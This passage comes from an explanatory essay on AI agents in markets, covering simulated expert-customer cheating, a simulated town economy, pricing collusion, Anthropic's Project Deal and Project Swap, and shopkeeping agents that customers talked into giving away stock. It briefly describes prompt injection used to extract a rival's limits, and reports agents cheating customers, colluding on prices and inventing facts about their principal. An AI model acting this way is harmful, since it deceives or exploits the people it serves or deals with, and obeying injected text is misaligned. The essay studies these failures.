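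With no rules, a selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, p. A customer then expects an average payoff of 0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p, and should pay no more than 3 if prices are whole numbers.

Things should improve if customers can see which treatment they received, because the expert must then charge the matching price. The two prices now reveal what the expert will do:

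| Price of cheap treatment | Price of thorough treatment | Expert's profit on each | What a selfish expert does | Customer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 and 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 and 0 | Always gives the cheap treatment | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Both experts charge 5 on average, so a customer has to work out their incentives to see that the second is a bad choice. The GPT-5.1 customers had answered every question about the rules correctly, but they looked at how low the prices were and ignored the expert's profit on each treatment. As a result, letting customers see the treatment worked no better than having no rules.

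When the agents met only once, most markets broke down because customers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most customers took part, but the experts kept cheating. Letting customers recognise an expert who had treated them badly had small and inconsistent effects. A rule that forced experts to fix every problem brought all the customers into the market, as it does with people.

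The experts' instructions mattered more than most of these rules. Experts with no stated objective cheated when they could, much like those told to be selfish. Experts told to dislike inequality almost never left a big problem unsolved, though they often sold thorough treatments to customers who didn't need them. Experts told to value everyone's total gain rarely cheated, but in single encounters they attracted customers with ruinously low prices.

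Most of the extra gains from these kinder objectives went to customers, so a firm has little reason to give its own agent such an objective unless honesty attracts business. Erlei and Meub cite an earlier experiment in which honest human experts won customers from selfish ones by handing their decisions to an AI agent whose objective the customers could see.

### A town where the transactions worked

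Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, built a much larger economy, modelled on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal. It has 762 businesses and 100 agents, who work, shop and talk. Some agents own businesses and can set prices and wages. The software tracks every rupee, so the researchers could see where money went.

They compared two-week runs in which a tourist arrived about every two hours with separate runs in which six arrived every hour.

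| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.5 |
| Revenue per business with sales (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Total wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

Twelve times as many tourists brought in 4.6 times as much revenue, but wages and prices barely differed, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Money that went directly to the agents didn't circulate either. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, they still had 97% of it 13 days later. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, although studies usually follow them for longer than two weeks.

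The same economy looks healthy when judged by task completion. About 96% of the agents' tool calls succeeded, excluding the tools for arranging and leaving conversations. This average is misleading even as a measure of reliability, because about 13% of attempted purchases failed.

A bigger problem is that a completion rate covers only what an agent tries to do. In a typical run, owners changed a price about 18 times out of some 28,000 tool calls. An owner who never thinks of raising prices in a crowded restaurant has no failed calls, just like one who raises them by the right amount. Similarly, Magentic's assistants completed a task by accepting the first offer, and Erlei and Meub's experts completed one by selling a useless treatment. Measuring economic skill requires comparing what the agent earned with what it could have earned by acting differently.

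The simulated town is weaker evidence that language models can't run businesses. Prices stayed the same partly because of how the researchers built the simulation, and real restaurants rarely reprint their menus within two weeks. The simulation didn't automatically link higher sales to higher wages, and owners had no need to offer more if their existing staff could serve the extra tourists. The researchers suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but haven't tested this.

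### From simulations to real markets

The closest real-world evidence on pricing comes from German petrol stations that used older software, not language models. Assad and colleagues (2024), cited by both Lee and Keppo et al., found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. As in the simulations, the effect depended on the combination of sellers. The study doesn't show that language models would raise prices by a similar amount.

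High prices are easier to sustain in the pricing simulations than in many real markets because no new seller can enter and undercut the others, and every seller sees all its rivals' prices. Both conditions vary across real markets. For example, petrol stations display their prices on signs, while a supplier negotiating privately with Walmart may never learn what a rival charged.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues at KAIST, 2026) argues that markets of two or three agents are too small to show effects such as herding, and that a group's behaviour can't reliably be inferred from its members. The pricing results fit the point about inferring group behaviour well. Small market size matters less for pricing, since two sellers are enough to raise a price and many local markets have no more than two. It is a more serious problem when small simulations are used to predict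 what would happen if millions of shoppers relied on the same assistant.

Running a simulation for longer can also change its conclusion. In the town, the correlation between the agents' wealth rankings at the start and the end was 0.96 after two weeks, but 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26. From the two-week result alone, a researcher would have concluded that wealth rankings barely change, although the longer results come from only five runs.

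Results for one model may also not hold for another. Regmi and colleagues found that replacing the model in the simulated town changed every outcome they compared, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. The simulations are therefore more useful for finding ways a market can go wrong than for predicting prices in a particular market.

The pricing experiments are more immediately useful to firms because they show how two copies of a model price against each other, which neither an interview nor a solo test would have warned a retailer about. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing advice might lead to collusion, it said that it would not. GPT-4 had also priced well when it was the only seller.

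## Trade and shopkeeping with real people

Trials that use people's own belongings don't need invented values, but researchers then can't calculate the surplus exactly. Instead, they compare prices for the same item, count deals and ask people what they think of the results.

### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had $100 to spend, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales. The agents then posted advertisements and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting the employees they represented,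 even before closing a deal.

The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The employees then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

One negotiation, over a broken folding bike, shows how gently the agents bargained in this market. The buyer's agent advertised for any kind of bike and mentioned that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent volunteered that its bike needed some work and asked for $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65, halfway between the two. A tougher seller who had just read about the $100 would have asked for more. Splitting the difference is a custom that helps bargainers settle on one of many possible prices, and it probably helped that both agents ran on the same model.

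### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent run on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants didn't know how the markets differed, or which one was real, until they had answered a survey about the results.

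If people had chosen their own models, the comparison would mean little, because those who picked Opus might also have owned better bikes or set more realistic prices. A coin toss has no connection with anyone's bike, so the two groups should differ only by chance in everything except the model. Many people also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, which let Anthropic compare them with themselves. To estimate the effect on the number of deals, it fitted

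deals = (a constant for each person) + β × (1 if the agent ran on Opus, 0 if on Haiku) + chance.

The constant accounts for whatever stays the same about a person in both markets, such as the goods they offered, so β measures the effect of the model. For prices, each item has its own constant, and the formula has separate terms for the seller's model and the buyer's.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of Opus over Haiku | p-value |
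|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, Opus selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, Opus buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. The median item sold for only $12, so the price effects are larger than they look. Some gaps were much wider. One seller's bike went to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let buyers bid it up to $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

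Anthropic acknowledges that, because only completed sales have a price, part of Opus's estimated price advantage may have come from finding keener buyers rather than from haggling, though this distinction matters little to the seller. The raw averages also exaggerate the gap between buyers. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those deals involved different items. The estimated difference for the same item is less than half of that $5.55 gap.

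The price advantage also almost cancels out when a Haiku seller and a Haiku buyer both switch to Opus, since the estimated price changes by only 2.68 − 2.45 = $0.23. The same may be true of the extra deals. The real market, where everybody had Opus, produced 186 of the four markets' 782 deals, so the other three averaged 199. If stronger agents simply found more good trades, the real market should have had more deals than average. This is only one market, but it suggests that Opus users in the mixed markets got some of their extra deals at the expense of Haiku users who wanted the same things.

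Random assignment within a shared market therefore measures how much a person gains from having a better agent than others, but not what happens when everyone upgrades. If the stronger model costs more to run, the choice resembles the café game. Each person may do better by paying for it whatever the others do, but if everyone pays, they could all gain almost nothing.

### Why people did not notice

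Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. The average could be near 4 even if many deals were unfair, provided they favoured each side equally often. But people's satisfaction with their deals also hardly depended on the model.

The survey also asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with weaker agents often didn't notice their disadvantage. I think the ranking is weak evidence for that, and some people may well have noticed. Even if 70% of people truly preferred what Opus got them, a sample of 28 would produce a statistically significant result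 only about half the time.

It would be understandable if most didn't. People averaged between five and six deals each, so a difference of about $2.50 a deal adds up to roughly $14. The four sets also contained different things, so someone who got a bike in one market and a lamp in another would probably rank them by how much they wanted a bike. And a seller who would have taken $30 for a broken bike is pleased to get $38 if they don't know about the $65.

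The survey showed people all four results, but someone who sends an agent to sell a bike learns only one price and has no second market to compare it with. A company that judges its negotiating agent by customer satisfaction could therefore lose money on every deal without finding out. Having two agents sell the same items, as Anthropic did, is a much better test.

### Asking for a hard bargain

Some participants told Claude to negotiate hard, and others wanted to be nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, which could easily be chance. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could also easily be chance.

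The cowboy shows that the agents could follow instructions about style, so they probably weren't just ignoring requests to bargain hard. But the evidence that tough instructions don't work is weaker than the evidence that the model matters. Anthropic assigned the models at random, whereas people chose their own instructions, and those who asked for a hard bargain may have differed in other ways. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for aggressive buyers, calculated from the p-value, runs from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, which includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), whom Anthropic cites, found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

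The choice of participants may also explain why toughness made so little difference. They were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude, they were spending money the company had given them, and they would see the other party again at work. One told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". The 46% who said they would pay for such a service are a poor guide to whether the public would.

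Random assignment makes the comparison of Opus and Haiku fair among these people, but the gap could be quite different elsewhere, and might be larger among strangers trying to exploit a weak agent. Stanford HAI reports that in simulated negotiations, weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents.

### Trading well for the wrong book

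One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his tastes well and may have paid a good price, but it didn't know he had the same board and couldn't ask him once trading began. Another agent made up facts about its principal. While two agents were arranging for a participant to lend out her dog for a day, one of them apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human chatting online. This did no harm among colleagues, but an agent that invents details about a used car could land its principal in a legal dispute.

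These errors differ from bad bargaining because, in game-theoretic terms, the agent has the wrong payoffs. It may predict the other side perfectly and choose a best response, but that response maximizes payoffs that differ from its principal's.

Project Swap, Anthropic's sequel from September 2026, measured this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. Each employee also ranked ten books, and their agent's ranking agreed with theirs on the order of 61% of the pairs of books.

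Ten books make 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. An agent that guessed would get about 22 of them right, and 61% is about 27, so the conversation helped the agent get about five more pairs right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it may be, since people find it hard to predict which novel a friend will enjoy. The agent was still wrong about nearly two pairs in every five. Not all of these mistakes matter equally, because an agent that recognises its principal's favourite book does little harm by confusing the eighth with the ninth.

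Three average scores can separate the losses due to poor knowledge from those due to poor trading. Suppose that people score the books out of ten, and that the best possible distribution would average 8. If the agents distributed the books as well as possible given their beliefs about their principals, the average would be 6. Their actual trades average 5.5. Poor knowledge therefore lowers the average by 2 points, and poor trading lowers it by another half point. These figures are invented, but they match Anthropic's finding that poor knowledge did more damage than poor trading.

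This changes where a firm should spend money. In the invented example, a perfect negotiator would gain at most half a point, while a better interview could gain up to 2 points. The balance could easily differ for a purchasing agent. A company that needs 10,000 identical bolts can state exactly what it wants, so more of its losses would come from bargaining.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Because the books and conversations stayed the same, it could attribute any difference larger than the ordinary variation between runs to the change in model or instructions. People couldn't have repeated the event this way because they would have remembered the earlier trades. The reruns are simulations, but they use real people's preferences, so they are a useful compromise between a real market and one with invented values.

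### People, language models and a calculating program

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built statistical program played the same bargaining game. The people played for real money. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, while each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. Over nine rounds, the players take turns proposing a swap, such as four red chips for five green ones. The other two each accept or refuse without knowing the other's choice, and if both accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade. Everyone can see who holds which chips, but not what the chips are worth to the others.

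The people played in groups of three, with two, three or four colours of chip. They received a $4 fee plus the gain from their final chips, and earned about $12 on average. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language model agents and groups of statistical agents. Nobody could send messages, so persuasion played no part.

The statistical agent models its opponents explicitly by keeping a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. Like the buyer of the desk, it then makes the offer with the highest expected gain.

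Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to the agent, and the agent evaluates an offer of four of them. Before any trades, it treats each opponent's value for a red chip as equally likely to be anywhere from 10 cents to $1.

| Green chips requested for four red | Gain if accepted | Chance that someone accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.20 | 80% | $0.96 |
| 5 | $1.70 | 66% | $1.12 |
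| 6 | $2.20 | 48% | $1.05 |

It asks for five. If both opponents refuse, it rules out values above 62.5 cents per red chip for either of them and recalculates.

The statistical agents gained the most in all three versions of the game. With two colours, they achieved 74% of the largest total gain possible without making anyone worse off. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did significantly worse. Having the models consider several proposals before choosing one made no significant difference. The researchers also tried two newer small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but left them out of the main comparison because they failed to make basic profitable trades.

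GPT-4o and the human players reached similar totals but bargained in quite different ways, which the totals alone would not show. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, and they often mentioned fairness in a questionnaire afterwards. The language models frequently offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. These proposals gained them little, but the other players usually accepted. The statistical agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

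The language models were also slightly more likely to accept a swap that left them with too few chips for a better one later. This is more a failure to plan ahead than to predict what others will do, although the two are hard to separate when the better offer has to come from someone else.

The main weakness of the comparison is that each kind of player traded only with its own kind. The statistical agent assumes that others will accept any swap that leaves them better off, which its copies were built to do. People often refuse deals they consider unfair, even when refusing leaves them worse off, so they would probably turn down more offers than the agent predicts. A refusal in this game also used up only a turn, whereas a supplier who receives a string of greedy offers may stop answering. Qian and colleagues make a similar point about repeated dealings that depend on trust.

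### Tough agents, warm agents and the company they keep

In the MIT-led competition, warmer agents got better outcomes than ruthless ones. In the book trades, however, agents told to be tough and unsparing had a small advantage, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on Financial Times coverage. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that ranked lower for their principals so that every agent could get a book.

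This could explain the advantage, since toughness helps when others give way, as in the game of chicken. If every agent were equally tough, more trades would fail and the advantage might disappear. The MIT-led competition, which had many ruthless entrants, was closer to that situation. Neither result shows that one style is best against everyone.

Whether the cooperative agents behaved well depends on whom they were working for. The event's goal was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy, and giving way served that goal. But the person who got a less suitable book might have preferred an agent that put its own principal first. People normally expect this of a lawyer or an estate agent, but the norms of an office book swap are different. An agent has to work out which norms apply, and a five-minute conversation about novels may not give it enough information to do so.

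The competition's agents, which negotiated over matters such as employment contracts and leases, also used a tactic that would be useless against a person. In one negotiation, 凤凰网 reports, an agent tried to obtain the other side's private information by *prompt injection*. This means writing a message so that the model reading it treats part of the text as an instruction from its own principal or developer. A landlord's agent might, for example, include a line telling the reader to state the highest rent its client can afford. A model that obeyed this line would lose most of the surplus before the bargaining began, even if it was good at predicting offers.

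Vaccaro sees two possible effects on inequality. Good agents could give bargaining skill to people who lack the time to learn it and the money to hire a negotiator. But if the people with the most resources also use the strongest agents, their existing advantage will grow. The price results in Project Deal fit the second concern, because the stronger model's advantage came almost entirely from facing a weaker one.

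### Shopkeeping as a game against customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the vending simulations, also had an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's office. The agent, called Claudius, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Willison quotes from its instructions in *Project Vend*. They made Claudius the owner of a vending machine, with the task of making a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. They also warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and stated roughly how many items the machine could hold.

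On their own, these lines describe something close to a single-agent task of choosing products, ordering sensible quantities and watching the balance. But the agent also set prices and talked on Slack with customers, who could try to influence it. Anthropic reports that its employees, who were customers, immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

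The agent did less well at noticing a good deal. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink available online in the United States for $15, and the agent failed to take up the offer. It missed a profit of up to $85, before delivery costs, even though it needed only to compare two prices and nobody had outwitted it. The offer might have been a joke, but the agent could have asked for payment first.

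PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked the shopkeeping agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. Nobody could have talked an ordinary vending machine into this. The ability to hold a conversation makes an agent more useful than a vending machine, but in this shop it also let customers get goods for free.

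The evidence from both shops comes from case reports without a comparison group, so it can't show how often an agent would fail or which change would have prevented the failure. The customers were also unusual, since journalists get a story if the agent fails and AI researchers enjoy finding its weak points. Most shoppers have less time to look for weaknesses, but there are more of them, and a trick that works once can spread online within hours. Still, the newsroom case is enough to refute the assumption that an agent able to manage stock can be left unsupervised with people who want the stock for free.

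Refusing dangerous requests and refusing bad deals also seem to be different skills. A request for help in making a harmful substance is wrong whoever asks, so a developer can train a model to refuse it every time. But discounts are often good business, and a rule against all of them would lose sales to honest customers. The agent has to judge each customer's reasons, including whether they are true.

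One remedy is to take some decisions away from the agent. Ordinary software could block any sale below cost, however persuasive the customer, just as Lio's customers cap what their purchasing agent may negotiate alone. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic was considering related questions in October 2026, including how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other agents. The company has also explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. It wants agents to be sceptical but not paranoid, which is sensible given that o3 hoarded information from colleagues who had nothing to take from it.

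Newer models can run a simulated shop profitably, as Claude Opus 5 did in Andon Labs' August 2026 contest. But sales in the solo version of that simulation depend on things like price and weather, whereas journalists talked the newsroom shop's agent out of its stock, including a PlayStation. A high balance in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that the same agent could resist that kind of persuasion.
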